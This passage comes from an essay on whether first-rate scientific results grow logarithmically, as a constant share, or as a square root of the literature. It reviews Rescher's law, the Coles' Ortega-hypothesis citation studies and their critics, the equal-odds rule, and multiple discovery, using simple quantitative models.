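| 0.01 | 1,500 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 9.6 | 14.8 |
| 0.001 | 15,000 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 9.3 | 13.9 |

As γ falls to 0, Q^γ tends to 1, so the strictest level contains only one result, however large the field becomes. In the limit, the annual pace of new results is constant at zero. At γ = 0.01, a field with a million papers would produce less than one new result in a thousand years, even if its literature doubled every 15 years.

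The last two columns do approach the natural logarithm (ln), which is 2.3 times the base-10 logarithm and equals 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. They do so because 1 is subtracted from Q^γ and the remainder is divided by γ, which means multiplying it by 100 at γ = 0.01 and by 1,000 at γ = 0.001. This multiplication makes up for the disappearance of new results as the standard gets stricter. The step is mathematically legitimate, but nothing in the idea of graded quality explains why the number of discoveries should include a multiplier that grows in this way.

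The logarithm also conflicts with the levels below it. Every first-rate result must also meet any lower standard, so first-rate results can never outnumber those at a lower level. Yet for a stock of a million papers, the base-10 logarithm gives six first-rate results, while the level at γ = 0.1 contains only four. The logarithm remains larger until the stock reaches ten billion papers. Giving the logarithm a smaller multiplier would remove the conflict at γ = 0.1, but it would recur at some lower γ. Rescher can avoid it by using only a few levels with fairly large exponents, but then the scale stops well short of the logarithm and he has to add the top level separately.

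In a note to *Epistemology*, Rescher connects the two in another way. The logarithm of I^k is k times the logarithm of I, so if scientists extract first-rate knowledge only from important work, and important work grows as √I, knowledge still grows as the logarithm of the whole literature. The algebra is correct, and it shows that the law of logarithmic returns does not depend on whether one starts from all papers or only the important ones. But in both cases Rescher assumes that the final step from information to first-rate knowledge is logarithmic.

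The claim about the top level therefore needs its own evidence. If historians found that important results had doubled every thirty years, they would have good grounds for the square-root law at that level, but crucial insights might still have doubled every sixty years instead of arriving at a constant pace.

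## The Cole brothers, the Ortega hypothesis and the critics of citation evidence

Rescher's law and its rivals concern how many first-rate results a literature contains, not whether the rest of the literature helps to produce them. In 1972 the American sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole argued that most of the rest does not help, and that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists. They judged importance by citations, so in this section first-rate work means work that other scientists cite unusually often.

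### What the Coles tested and what Ortega wrote

The Coles used the name "Ortega hypothesis" for the view they opposed, that great scientists could not make their breakthroughs without the many small discoveries of average scientists. The opposing view is called the Newton hypothesis, after Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. It holds that major advances rest mainly on earlier major work by a few scientists.

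The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre". But Hoerman and Nowicke showed in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing* (1995) that he did not hold the hypothesis named after him. Ortega wanted a cultivated minority to lead society. He had a low opinion of scientists in general and counted them among the masses, because each knew only a specialty. When the Coles quoted his remark about mediocre men, they left out five sentences without marking the gap. In those sentences, Ortega explains that mediocre people succeed in science because much of the work is mechanical and almost anyone can do it by following an established method.

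Száva-Kováts had already objected to the Coles' use of Ortega in *Az „Ortega-hipotézis" hivatkozatelemzéses „cáfolata"* (1981), a Hungarian critique of their method, but he read the philosopher differently. In his view, Ortega recognised a scientific elite and thought that everything depended on it. Ortega had repeated the physicist Hermann Weyl's opinion that physics would be lost if ten or twelve particular people suddenly died. On either reading, Ortega granted that mediocre scientists get results but never claimed that great scientists need them. The hypothesis could still be true, and it is still called the Ortega hypothesis.

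### The 1972 study

For *The Ortega Hypothesis* (*Science*, 1972), the Coles started from 120 university physicists who differed in age, output, awards and the prestige of their departments. They picked the most cited paper by each of 84 of these physicists, leaving out review articles. They then drew a random third of the scientists cited in those papers and looked them up in the directory *American Men of Science*. This gave 385 cited physicists to compare with 1,308 university physicists in general. Száva-Kováts and the science blog Nintil report the results.

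| | Cited physicists | University physicists in general |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in one of the top nine departments | 60% | 21% |
| Had at least 60 citations in the 1965 index | 43% | 8% |
| Had at least one award | 70% | 26% |

The Coles concluded that a small part of the profession produces most of the work that physicists use in their best papers.

They then found that the more citations a paper had, the more of its own references went to prominent physicists. They had reasoned that if Ortega was right, the best papers should draw on little-known physicists as much as lesser papers do. In papers with at least 20 citations, 54 percent of the references went to scientists who had 60 or more citations. In the best papers, 45 percent of the references went to the work of at most 200 people and their collaborators.

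Two further tests started from papers of outstanding importance. A well-known physicist, whom the Coles did not name, chose the five most important papers of the previous ten years in particle physics. All but one of the 107 American authors cited in these papers worked in a top-nine department or another leading institution. The Coles also took the ten papers most cited in the 1965 volume of *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal. The 299 scientists cited in those ten papers averaged 135 citations that year, while the average author in the index had about six.

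Finally, the Coles examined 36 papers with only 3 to 23 citations in the journal. These papers cited 837 physicists, of whom 54 percent had at least 60 citations. The Coles inferred that even scientists whose own work has little influence depend mainly on the elite.

They also pointed out how little use physicists made of most papers. Eighty percent of the articles that *Physical Review* published in 1963 had four citations or fewer in the 1966 index, and 47 percent had one or none. These counts cover a single year, so an article cited twice a year for twenty years would fall in the 80 percent despite receiving 40 citations in total.

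From this the Coles drew the "tentative conclusion" that reducing the number of scientists might not slow progress. According to Nintil, they had in mind roughly halving the number of new physics PhDs, and they thought each remaining scientist should have more resources. Dixon (1972) was less cautious, writing in *Shoddy research*, published in *The Spectator*, that the Coles had "demolished" the idea that humble research prepares the way for genius. He then asked why one should not curb the number of unproductive scientists.

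### Why reference lists favour the highly cited

Much of the Coles' evidence would have been the same under either hypothesis. A paper with a hundred citations appears in a hundred times as many reference lists as a paper with one, so references picked at random will mostly be to highly cited work.

Suppose a field has 100 physicists. Eight of them have 100 citations each, and the other 92 have five each. The average is about 13. The eight receive 800 of the field's 1,260 citations, or 63 percent. Someone who picks citations at random and looks up the recipients will find that they have 65 citations on average, five times the average for the field. This happens even if brilliant and mediocre papers cite in exactly the same way.

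The Coles' finding that 8 percent of physicists supplied 43 percent of the cited authors is a result of this kind, as is the contrast between 135 citations and six. Both confirm that citations are very unequal, but neither shows that great papers rely on the elite more than other papers do. The table also shows that many of the cited physicists were outside the elite by at least one measure. Of those cited, 57 percent had fewer than 60 citations, 40 percent worked outside the top nine departments and 30 percent had no award. Little-known scientists were probably even more common among all those the 84 papers cited, because, as Száva-Kováts noted, the sample could include only people listed in the directory.

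The comparison between better and lesser papers is stronger evidence, since unequal citations alone would give both groups the same mix of references. But the sample of 36 papers weakens that evidence. In that sample, 54 percent of the cited authors had at least 60 citations, the same percentage as for references in the best papers. One figure is a share of authors and the other a share of references, so they are not quite comparable. Still, they suggest that physicists of moderate influence cited the elite about as heavily as the most influential ones did, which is what the Coles said they would expect if Ortega was right.

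The Ortega hypothesis also probably does not predict equal citing. As the Coles first stated it, the hypothesis is that great work needs minor work. A great paper might cite elite scientists in nine of its ten references and still have been impossible without the tenth.

### A test on ten million references

Researchers who repeated the study in criminology and sociology got similar results from small samples. In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) used a far larger sample. They took the articles and conference papers that 6,578 journals published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences, and followed almost ten million references from these papers to work published since 1996.

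They sorted both the citing and the cited papers into six classes by citation rank, from the top 1 percent down to the bottom half. They counted citations over the five years after publication so that papers of different ages could be compared. They took the Ortega hypothesis to predict that highly cited and less cited papers would cite medium-impact work equally often. The Newton hypothesis predicts that highly cited papers cite the top 1 percent more often than less cited papers do.

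The results favored the Newton hypothesis in all four fields. Papers in the top 1 percent cited other top papers more than papers in the lower classes did, and papers of medium impact cited more medium-impact work. The gap was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences and smaller again in the social sciences. From the graph for the life sciences, Nintil reads that over half of the top papers' references were to other top papers. Because this study compares classes of citing papers, the unequal distribution of citations cannot explain its result.

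To test whether scientists simply cite whatever is already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002. Most papers published in 2003 were written in 2002 or earlier, before anyone could know which 2002 papers would be cited most. The pattern hardly changed, which is good evidence against the idea that scientists lazily copy well-known references.

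It does not rule out every effect of fame. An author writing in 2002 could not know how often a new paper would be cited, but could see that it came from a famous laboratory or had appeared in *Nature*. Authors also cite their own recent work and that of their colleagues. A large and successful research programme will therefore produce highly cited papers that cite one another, and Bornmann and colleagues could not remove such self-citations. The breadth of the fields is also a problem, because within the life sciences, a paper from a busy specialty with long reference lists is more likely to be highly cited, and so are the papers it cites.

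The study could also follow only a minority of the references. The database covered 43 percent of references in the life sciences, 31 percent in the physical and health sciences, and only 3 percent in the social sciences. It left out most books, older papers and minor journals, where one might expect to find much of the humble work.

Bornmann and colleagues admit that a notable percentage of the work cited in top papers has only medium impact, and that nobody knows whether scientists could have made the important advances by drawing on the top work alone. This is a large concession, because the Ortega hypothesis is about this question. They still suggest that funders might concentrate money on the elite, especially in the life and health sciences, and ask for further studies to test whether progress would suffer.

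### Influence that leaves no citation

All these studies assume that reference lists record what scientists used. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts attacked this assumption in 1986 and again in a 1987 paper on the Ortega hypothesis. They argued that scientists leave out much of what influenced them and learn about earlier work largely from conversation and secondary literature.

Omitted citations can make a literature look more elitist than it is. Suppose a paper builds on ten modest earlier papers and cites them all. Later authors who rely on all of this work may cite only the paper that brought it together. That paper becomes famous, while the ten earlier ones seem to have had no influence after their first use. Száva-Kováts mentions large surveys from the 1960s in which more than 10 percent of journal papers contained no references.

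Physicists had raised a related objection in letters to *Science*, published with a reply by the Coles as *Citation Analysis* (Goudsmit, McGervey and colleagues, 1974). Experimenters depend on instruments and techniques that many people have improved over the years, but they seldom cite those people. A theoretical paper is relevant to more later research than a single measurement is, so it receives more citations. Citation counts may therefore favour theory over the experimental work that theorists need.

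Hoerman and Nowicke found evidence of careless citing in the debate over the Ortega hypothesis. Seven articles repeated the Coles' quotation from Ortega, and six of them reproduced the same three copying errors, including the missing sentences. One author called the book *The Revolution of the Masses*, and two others repeated the mistake in two papers. Of 26 articles that used the term "Ortega hypothesis", none corrected the misreading of Ortega, and only 14 cited the Coles, who had coined the term. Many authors had apparently cited a book they had never opened and left out the source that had really influenced them.

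The Coles had anticipated part of this criticism in 1972, when they accepted that some citations are ceremonial and that authors sometimes fail to cite an important predecessor out of carelessness or ignorance, or because everyone already takes the result for granted. They thought reference lists were more likely to exaggerate influence than to miss it. When the MacRobertses renewed the attack, Cole and Cole (1987) replied in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis: Milestone or millstone?*

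Their best defence is that the missing citations need not belong to average scientists. Biologists constantly use PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, without citing the people who developed it. Nintil argues that if every mention of PCR counted as a citation, citations would be distributed even more unequally. Száva-Kováts similarly argues against the Coles that the greatest results become so familiar that authors stop citing them, so citation counts miss the work of the true elite. In the case that Hoerman and Nowicke studied, the missing citations belonged to the Coles, who were well known.

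The elite's share of influence depends on who supplied the influences that went uncited. Suppose the elite receives 54 percent of references, and that for every reference there is one equally important uncited influence. The elite's share of all influence falls to 37 percent if it supplied 20 percent of the uncited influences, and rises to 67 percent if it supplied 80 percent. Nobody has measured the elite's share of uncited influences for science as a whole. The MacRobertses therefore give good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but they do not show that the truth lies closer to the Ortega hypothesis.

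### Whether chance makes the elite

Turner and Chubin (1976), in *Another Appraisal of Ortega, the Coles, and Science Policy*, proposed a third view, the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, named after the biblical book in which "time and chance" decide who succeeds. In this account, scientists differ only a little in ability, but some happen to make an important discovery, and the prestige it brings leads to more attention and success. The sociologist Robert Merton had called this tendency for the famous to become more famous the Matthew effect. Price's model of cumulative advantage shows that the idea is at least possible, since it produces a small, dominant elite from authors who all start with the same chances.

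The Coles had evidence that citations reflect more than fame. Physicists who won the Nobel Prize between 1955 and 1965 averaged 58 citations in the 1961 index, compared with 5.5 for other scientists. The prize itself did not create this prominence, since future winners averaged 62 citations and those who had won between 1957 and 1961 averaged 42. However, the future winners may already have been famous for other reasons.

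More recent research also suggests that prestige has only a modest effect on citations. Nintil describes a 2013 study in which Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined scientists who received a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American funder of biomedical research. The appointment could not have improved papers they had already published, so any extra citations to those papers would be due to prestige. The gain was about one citation per paper. It came mostly from papers published in the year before the appointment, and papers at least two years old gained nothing.

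This counts against a strong version of the chance view, but not against every version. The scientists in these studies had already succeeded, so the studies provide little evidence about luck early in a career. Prestige can also bring money, equipment and good students, which help a scientist do better work, not just get more citations for the same work. Száva-Kováts criticised the Coles for ignoring equipment. Important experiments in particle physics needed enormous machines that only a few laboratories had, so the main results would have come from those laboratories even if equally able physicists worked elsewhere.

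Bornmann and colleagues took the Ecclesiastes hypothesis to predict no connection between a paper's impact and the impact of the papers it cites. They found a connection and rejected the hypothesis. But Turner and Chubin can accept the connection. If a lucky discovery opens a fruitful line of research, the next important papers will cite it. The discovery would then be important even though chance determined who made it.

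The chance view leads to nearly the opposite policy conclusion from the one the Coles drew. If every physicist has the same small chance of making a major discovery, dismissing half of them halves the expected number of major discoveries, even though a few people made all the earlier ones.

### From rarely cited to dispensable

Suppose citations did measure influence perfectly. It would still not follow that science could do without the scientists whom others rarely cite.

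The Coles assumed that work contributes to progress only if eminent scientists use it. Száva-Kováts objected that this decides the question in advance, because the dispute is about whether progress depends on anyone else. The assumption also leaves out indirect use. According to Nintil, the Coles estimated that non-elite scientists produced 15 to 20 percent of the work cited in important papers. Suppose a great paper has 20 references, four of them to ordinary work. If each of the 16 elite papers it cites also cites four ordinary papers, there may be up to 64 more ordinary papers that the great paper does not cite but may depend on.

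The Coles replied that ordinary scientists have many "functional equivalents", meaning people who could have done the same work. It would be hard to replace the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed quarks, but much easier to replace someone he cited once. They said the same of laboratory technicians, who often do vital work that many other people could do.

This is probably true of most individuals, but it doesn't show that there are too many of them. A city can replace any one of its bus drivers, but it can't dismiss half of them and run the same service. If ten physicists could each have made a measurement that Gell-Mann needed, only one was necessary for it, but the other nine may have been busy with other measurements. Citations record only what happened with everyone present, so they can't show whether fewer scientists would have been enough. That depends on what the remaining scientists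 would have done in the others' absence.

Choosing whom to dismiss is also a problem. In Nintil's illustration of the Coles' argument, three leading scientists use one paper from each of 30 colleagues and nothing from their other 70. The leaders would lose nothing if managers dismissed those 70. But if managers could not tell the two groups apart and dismissed 70 people at random, the leaders would lose, on average, 21 of the 30 papers they need.

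The Coles believed that university departments could recognise promising applicants. They worried more that a shrinking profession might put off some of the brightest students, though they hoped better jobs for those who remained would attract such students. Their data could not settle this, because citations arrive only after a scientist has done the work. Nintil, which broadly accepts the Newton hypothesis, considers the evidence for an elite stronger than the evidence that anyone can identify its members in advance. Stephen Cole gave up the 1972 inference in 1985, after a study of newly hired physicists.

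It is unclear even who belongs to the elite. Donald Braben, who wrote *Scientific Freedom*, thinks that about 300 researchers transformed science in the twentieth century, but also that almost every serious researcher is capable of a great discovery at some point. If he is right, a funder who supported only proven scientists would miss many of the people about to make one. Nintil also cites a 2014 study by John Ioannidis and colleagues, who counted 15 million scientists with publications between 1996 and 2011. Only 1 percent had published every year, but their names were on 87 percent of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. But these papers may well have had other authors from the remaining 99 percent, and nobody could have known in 1996 who would publish every year.

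The Coles also considered that average scientists teach. They answered that the elite trains its own successors, noting that 80 percent of American Nobel laureates and 69 percent of the members of the National Academy of Sciences had doctorates from nine universities. These figures can't be judged without knowing what share of all doctorates those universities awarded. The figures also leave out whoever taught the future laureates before graduate school.

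A real reduction in the number of scientists would be better evidence than any count of references, but there has been no clean experiment. Nintil considers the reverse case, in which the number of American scientists and research spending rose sharply during the Second World War, but economic growth did not obviously speed up in the long run. This is weak evidence because many things besides science affect economic growth. It is also unclear whether most of the new scientists contributed nothing, or whether they all contributed but discoveries had become harder to make, as Rescher thought.

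### How an elite fits with each law

The Newton hypothesis and Rescher's law both suggest that most papers matter little, but the hypothesis is not in itself evidence for the law. It concerns who produces first-rate results and whose work they draw on, and doesn't address how the number of those results changes as the literature grows, which is the subject of Rescher's law.

If 1 percent of scientists always make all the major discoveries, and each of them makes one per decade, a field of 1,000 scientists makes ten per decade. When the field grows to 10,000 scientists, this elite grows from ten to 100 and makes 100 discoveries per decade. If papers per scientist stay the same, total output also rises tenfold, so first-rate results remain a constant share of it. This is as far from the logarithmic law as any of the three views, even though 99 percent of scientists contribute nothing to those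 results.

The Ortega hypothesis is equally compatible with Rescher's law. Suppose each major discovery requires the literature to grow by the same percentage, and every paper in that growth is necessary. The number of major discoveries then grows as the logarithm of total output, which is Rescher's law. The table lists the combinations.

| | First-rate results are a constant share | First-rate results grow as the logarithm |
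|---|---|---|
| **Newton hypothesis** | The elite grows with the field, and each member discovers as much as before | The elite grows with the field, but each member discovers less as the easy problems run out |
| **Ortega hypothesis** | Each major discovery needs the same number of minor papers | Each major discovery needs more minor papers than the last |

Evidence about reference lists can at best help us choose between the rows, but choosing between the columns requires counting first-rate results over time. Both choices matter for predicting whether a large increase in minor papers, including any that AI writes, would speed up major discoveries.

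One version of elitism produces the same pattern as Rescher's law. If the elite is a fixed number of people, say 200, and each keeps up the same pace, major discoveries arrive at a constant rate however many other scientists there are. While the literature grows exponentially, that constant rate looks like logarithmic returns. The two explanations lead to different predictions when output changes. Suppose a country stopped publishing the less important half of its papers and the elite carried on as before. The Coles' argument implies that nothing would be lost. Under Rescher's law, which counts every paper in the stock, whoever wrote it, the country would add half as many papers to the stock and, at first, contribute half as many first-rate results.

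## The view that first-rate work stays a constant share

The simplest argument for a constant share is that every paper has some chance of being first-rate, so twice as many papers should bring twice as many first-rate ones. This is true as long as the average chance doesn't fall as the field grows. It might fall because a growing field runs short of talented recruits, which would explain Price's claim that good scientists multiply more slowly than scientists in general. It might also fall because scientists make the easy discoveries first, as Rescher thought. The evidence for a constant share is stronger against Price's claim than against Rescher's. All of it relies on citations to measure quality, with thresholds ranging from a single citation to the top 1 percent of papers.

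### Physicists hired in boom and slump

American universities' hiring of new physicists rose sharply in the early 1960s and fell sharply afterwards. Stephen Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, used this swing to test Price's claim. They counted the new assistant professors in PhD-granting physics departments for each year from 1963 to 1975. If talent is scarce, departments must accept weaker candidates when they hire more people, so the share of each year's recruits who succeed should fall in the boom and recover in the slump.

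Cole and Meyer counted recruits as successful if their work was cited at least once in the first three years after appointment. According to Nintil, they used only *Physical Review* and *Physical Review Letters*, because other physics journals founded during those years would have given later recruits more chances to be cited. The share of successful recruits stayed roughly constant. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute to progress is proportional to the number who enter the field.

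This contradicts the policy conclusion of 1972. Cole and Meyer wrote that their data supported neither Price nor the earlier assumption that science could shrink without slowing down. They still found the inequality that the Coles had reported in 1972. Of the physicists hired between 1963 and 1965, 45 percent had no citations over eleven years, and only 25 percent had five or more for their work in at least one of the study's four periods. But Cole now expected a cut in hiring to reduce the number of well-cited scientists proportionally. If 200 of every 800 recruits do well-cited work and the share is constant, hiring 400 yields only 100 who do. In 1972 the Coles had assumed that most of the 400 missing recruits would be people whom nobody cited.

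The Coles had also believed that departments could recognise promising applicants, in which case the successful share should have risen when there were few posts to fill. It did not. Phelan and Cole (2000), in *Explaining International Differences in Scientific Productivity*, attribute this to physics becoming a less attractive career as jobs became scarce, so that able candidates gave up on it along with the rest. Nintil suggests another explanation, that departments cannot tell the good candidates from the best. Under either explanation, physics would have lost some good people when posts were cut.

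### Whether a larger field recruits weaker scientists

A single citation is such a low bar that counting the people who clear it could easily miss a shortage of outstanding ones. Suppose departments hire ten outstanding physicists each year, however many they recruit in total, and that all ten are cited, along with half of the other recruits. Doubling the number of recruits from 100 to 200 then halves the outstanding share, from 10 percent to 5, but lowers the cited share only from 55 percent to 52.5, a drop too small to notice in yearly groups of a few hundred.

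Phelan and Cole partly answer this objection by counting only papers with at least 40 citations, a stricter standard. They credited these papers to the countries where the authors worked. If countries that train more scientists must accept weaker ones, those with more scientists per head should produce fewer such papers per scientist. Instead, they found a moderate positive correlation. Some countries had many scientists and few highly cited papers, including India, China, Egypt, Romania and Nigeria. Phelan and Cole attribute this mainly to low national wealth. Wealth may also explain part of the positive correlation, since rich countries can afford both more scientists and better working conditions.

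Research funding follows a similar pattern. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* reports that in academic chemistry between 1990 and 2009, an extra $1 million for a university led to about 19 more articles and 260 more citations. Each extra article cost a little over $50,000, about the same as the average article, so universities were not paying more and more for each additional one. Each extra article also brought nearly 14 citations, though total citations do not show how many of the articles were first-rate.

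None of this tests whether discoveries become harder to make as a field matures. Even Cole and Meyer compared only yearly intakes of different sizes, whereas Price's law is about the total number of scientists. Under the square-root law, a field of 10,000 physicists has 100 good physicists. Adding 100 newcomers raises that number by about 0.5, and adding 200 raises it by about 1. Doubling the intake therefore doubles the number of good recruits under Price's law too. The success rate would fall only as the whole field grew, by about 18 percent if the field grew by 50 percent. A roughly constant share over twelve years is good evidence that physics departments were not running out of capable applicants, but it can't rule out such a slow decline.

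### Easier citations

Citation inflation is another difficulty, since scientists may cite more freely as their field grows. If recruits became a fifth less likely to do citable work, but such work became a quarter more likely to be cited, the share of recruits with at least one citation would not change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). The share doing citable work could therefore have declined even though Cole and Meyer found that the share cited was constant.

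Their choice of two established journals reduces this problem, although those journals could have grown too. A better reply is that hiring rose and then fell, while inflation works in one direction. If inflation had hidden the effect of weaker recruits during the boom, the successful share should have jumped in the slump, when departments could be choosier and citations were still getting easier to get. They found no such jump. But steady inflation could still hide the exhaustion of easy problems for decades, because that would also proceed in one direction.

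### The equal-odds rule

Comparing scientists who publish at the same time avoids the problem of inflation. The psychologist Dean Simonton proposed that a creator's number of hits is, on average, proportional to the number of works they produce. He called this the equal-odds rule. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* quotes his description of the relationship as "positive, linear, stochastic, and stable".

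Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the rule as H = ρT + u, where T is the number of works, H is the number of hits and ρ is the average hit rate. If ρ is 0.03, a scientist with 100 papers can expect three hits, and one with 200 can expect six. The term u is the difference between a particular scientist's hits and this expectation, due to ability, luck or a good laboratory. The rule allows for perfectionists, who publish little but nearly always with great impact, and for mass producers, who publish a lot but are rarely cited. It requires only that prolific scientists have the same hit rate, on average, as everyone else.

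In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues (2020) considered a stricter version, in which every creator has the same underlying hit rate, and calculated how much results would vary by chance alone. If results in real careers vary more than this, some creators have a higher underlying hit rate than others.

Forthmann and Dumas tested the ordinary rule on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The number of papers a surgeon wrote correlated at 0.61 with total citations and at 0.86 with the number of papers cited at least once. As the rule implies, a model with a fixed average hit rate predicted the data better than a straight line free to take any slope and intercept. But the sample left out surgeons who wrote many papers without becoming known. Charles Elsberg came close to being such a case, ranking 42nd for citations relative to his output.

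Scientists who publish more may be more talented or better funded, so Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *And, not or*, compared each scientist's more productive years with his or her less productive ones. They used nearly 200,000 papers by more than 1,600 members of the US National Academy of Sciences. In years when a member published more, his or her best paper usually had more citations and the worst had fewer, while the average was about the same. The pattern hardly changed when they randomly shuffled each member's citation counts among that member's papers. A productive year therefore brings a better best paper mainly because it contains more attempts. There was a small trade-off, since the best papers of productive years had slightly fewer citations than chance predicted.

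The rule also seems to hold in creative careers outside science. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, found that a person's most successful work is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of works.

The largest test supported this view in only some fields. Sandström and van den Besselaar (2016), in *Quantity and/or Quality*, followed about 48,000 researchers in Sweden and counted how many of their papers were among the roughly 3.5 percent most cited in each subject. In environmental science, biology and agriculture, top papers rose in proportion to output. In the life sciences, physical sciences, engineering and psychology, they rose faster. Life scientists with a single paper averaged 0.02 top papers, while those with nine to sixteen averaged 0.51, about twice what proportional growth would give. In the social sciences, top papers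 rose more slowly than output, and in computer science, mathematics and the humanities they levelled off.

Across all fields, the most productive 6.3 percent of these researchers wrote 37 percent of the papers and 53 percent of the most-cited 1 percent. This does not mean that writing more makes each paper better. The most prolific researchers are often senior people whose names appear on papers by students and junior colleagues. Each author received full credit for a joint paper, so a professor's forty papers may represent the work of a large, well-funded group.

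### From one scientist to a whole field

The equal-odds rule compares scientists who face the same hit rate, but that rate may change as the field grows. So even if the rule held exactly for every scientist, the field's share of first-rate work might not stay constant.

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in 1950, and one in 100 is first-rate. In 2000 it publishes 10,000, and one in 1,000 is first-rate. In both years, a scientist who writes twice as many papers as a colleague can expect twice as many first-rate ones. But the field as a whole produces ten first-rate papers in both years, which is Rescher's constant pace.

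A lottery with a fixed number of prizes works the same way. Someone who buys twice as many tickets roughly doubles their chance of winning, but if everybody does so, the number of winners stays the same. One scientist's extra papers barely change the odds for others, whereas ten times as many papers from the whole field may use up the accessible problems.

Evidence about whole fields looks less favourable to a constant share. *Science is getting harder* reports that the numbers of scientists and papers have risen without a matching rise in discoveries that replace older ones. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* gives counts for nineteenth-century mathematics and physics that mostly fit the logarithm.

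### When several people make the same discovery

Growth can also reduce returns by sending several people after the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) adds many mathematical cases, including Kuratowski's theorem about which networks one can draw on a flat page without crossing lines. Two teams that make the same discovery produce two papers but only one new result. Citation counts don't reveal this duplication, because both papers may be highly cited. The evidence from physicists and from the equal-odds rule therefore cannot show how much effort goes into duplicates.

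Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects evidence on how common duplication is, which lists of famous cases do not show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, mostly in the natural sciences and mathematics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, about 2.5 percent of projects would be scooped before they were finished. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had more than one independent discoverer.

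Duplication is probably more common among important discoveries, because more people look for them. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on the others. Clancy uses 10 percent a year as an illustrative risk of duplication for important work.

In a simple model of how much this could matter, teams choose at random from a fixed set of solvable problems, and each team solves the one it chooses. The table gives the number of different discoveries, relative to today's, for different shares of teams that now duplicate someone else's result.

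| Research effort | Discoveries if 2.5% of teams duplicate now | Discoveries if 10% of teams duplicate now |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as much | 1.95 | 1.8 |
| Ten times as much | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 20 | 5.2 |

Doubling research causes little duplication even at the higher rate, but with a hundredfold increase, the teams solve almost every available problem and most of them repeat one another's work.

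Defenders of a constant share can reply that discoveries add new problems to work on. If the supply of problems grows as fast as the field, the duplicated share stays the same and returns remain proportional. The two estimates above are consistent with this. If annual output grows by 5 percent a year, it rises nearly eightfold in the 42 years between 1966 and 2008, the middle of the structural biology period. With a fixed set of problems, duplication would have risen from 2.5 percent to about 17 percent, far above the 2.9 percent in structural biology. This is only weak evidence, because the survey covered different fields and asked a different question.

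Scientists also do not choose their problems at random from one list. Clancy describes research on the First World War, which cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies. The two groups worked on increasingly different topics instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. Soviet and American mathematicians likewise developed different specialties during the Cold War. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

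Duplication therefore limits first-rate results most when scientists can recognise the important problems in advance, because extra researchers then crowd onto the same few targets. But some discoveries turn out to be important only years later. Few people compete to make those, so extra researchers are much less likely to repeat one another's work.

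## How the definition of first-rate decides which law holds

The studies of physicists and neurosurgeons counted work that passed a fixed threshold, such as one citation or forty. A different way of counting can give a different law for the same research. This is easiest to see in a model where each paper's quality is an independent random draw from a fixed distribution. Real research is not like this, but the model separates disagreements about what scientists achieve from disagreements about what to count.

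### Fixed bars and record results

If first-rate means passing a fixed quality bar, and one paper in a hundred passes it, then a thousand papers contain about ten first-rate results and a million contain about 10,000. This constant-share view holds wherever the bar is set, as long as neither the bar nor the distribution of paper quality changes.

Now suppose that only record results count, meaning those better than every earlier result in their field. The first paper is automatically a record, and the second has a 1/2 chance of beating it. The best of the first n papers is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so the chance that it is the latest one is 1/n. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in N papers:

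1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

This comes to 7.5 records for a thousand papers and 14.4 for a million. The argument uses only the papers' rank order, so the answer is the same whether they differ in quality slightly or enormously. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, calls it the stick-shuffling argument, because the last of n shuffled sticks has a 1/n chance of being the longest.

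Record results therefore follow the law of logarithmic returns. When a field already has I papers, each new one has a chance of about 1/I of beating them all, so a small batch of ΔI papers contains ΔI/I records on average. Rescher's ratio ΔI/I did not have this meaning in his own derivation. A field that grows by 5 percent a year averages one record every twenty years, whatever its size.

This standard is harsh, since it excludes papers that fall just short of the best ever. A more generous standard would count every paper that ranked among the ten best in its field when it appeared. The nth paper has a 10/n chance of doing so, so the total still grows as a logarithm, but with a larger multiplier. The table compares four standards applied to the same random draws.

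| A paper is first-rate if it | In 1,000 papers | In 1,000,000 papers | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a fixed bar that 1% pass | 10 | 10,000 | Constant share |
| Ranks in the top √n of the n papers so far | 62 | 1,999 | Square root |
| Ranks in the top ten so far | 56 | 125 | Logarithm |
| Is the best so far | 7.5 | 14.4 | Logarithm |

The second standard resembles Price's rising bar for eminent authors. Two people could agree on the quality of every paper and still support different laws, because one counts only a fixed number of results as great and the other counts every result that meets a fixed standard.

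Rescher's own seismological standard is a fixed threshold, so in this model first-rate results are a constant share of total output, which is the view he rejected. To defend the logarithmic law, he must either let the threshold rise, so that first-rate means close to the best so far, or argue, as he does in his argument about instruments, that the draws get worse or more expensive.

It would be hard to confirm the record formula from a single field. In a million papers, the number of records typically differs from 14.4 by three or four. The waits between records are also very uneven. The best of a million papers has an even chance of still being the best after the next million, and Wergen notes that the average wait for the next record is infinite.

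### How good the best result is

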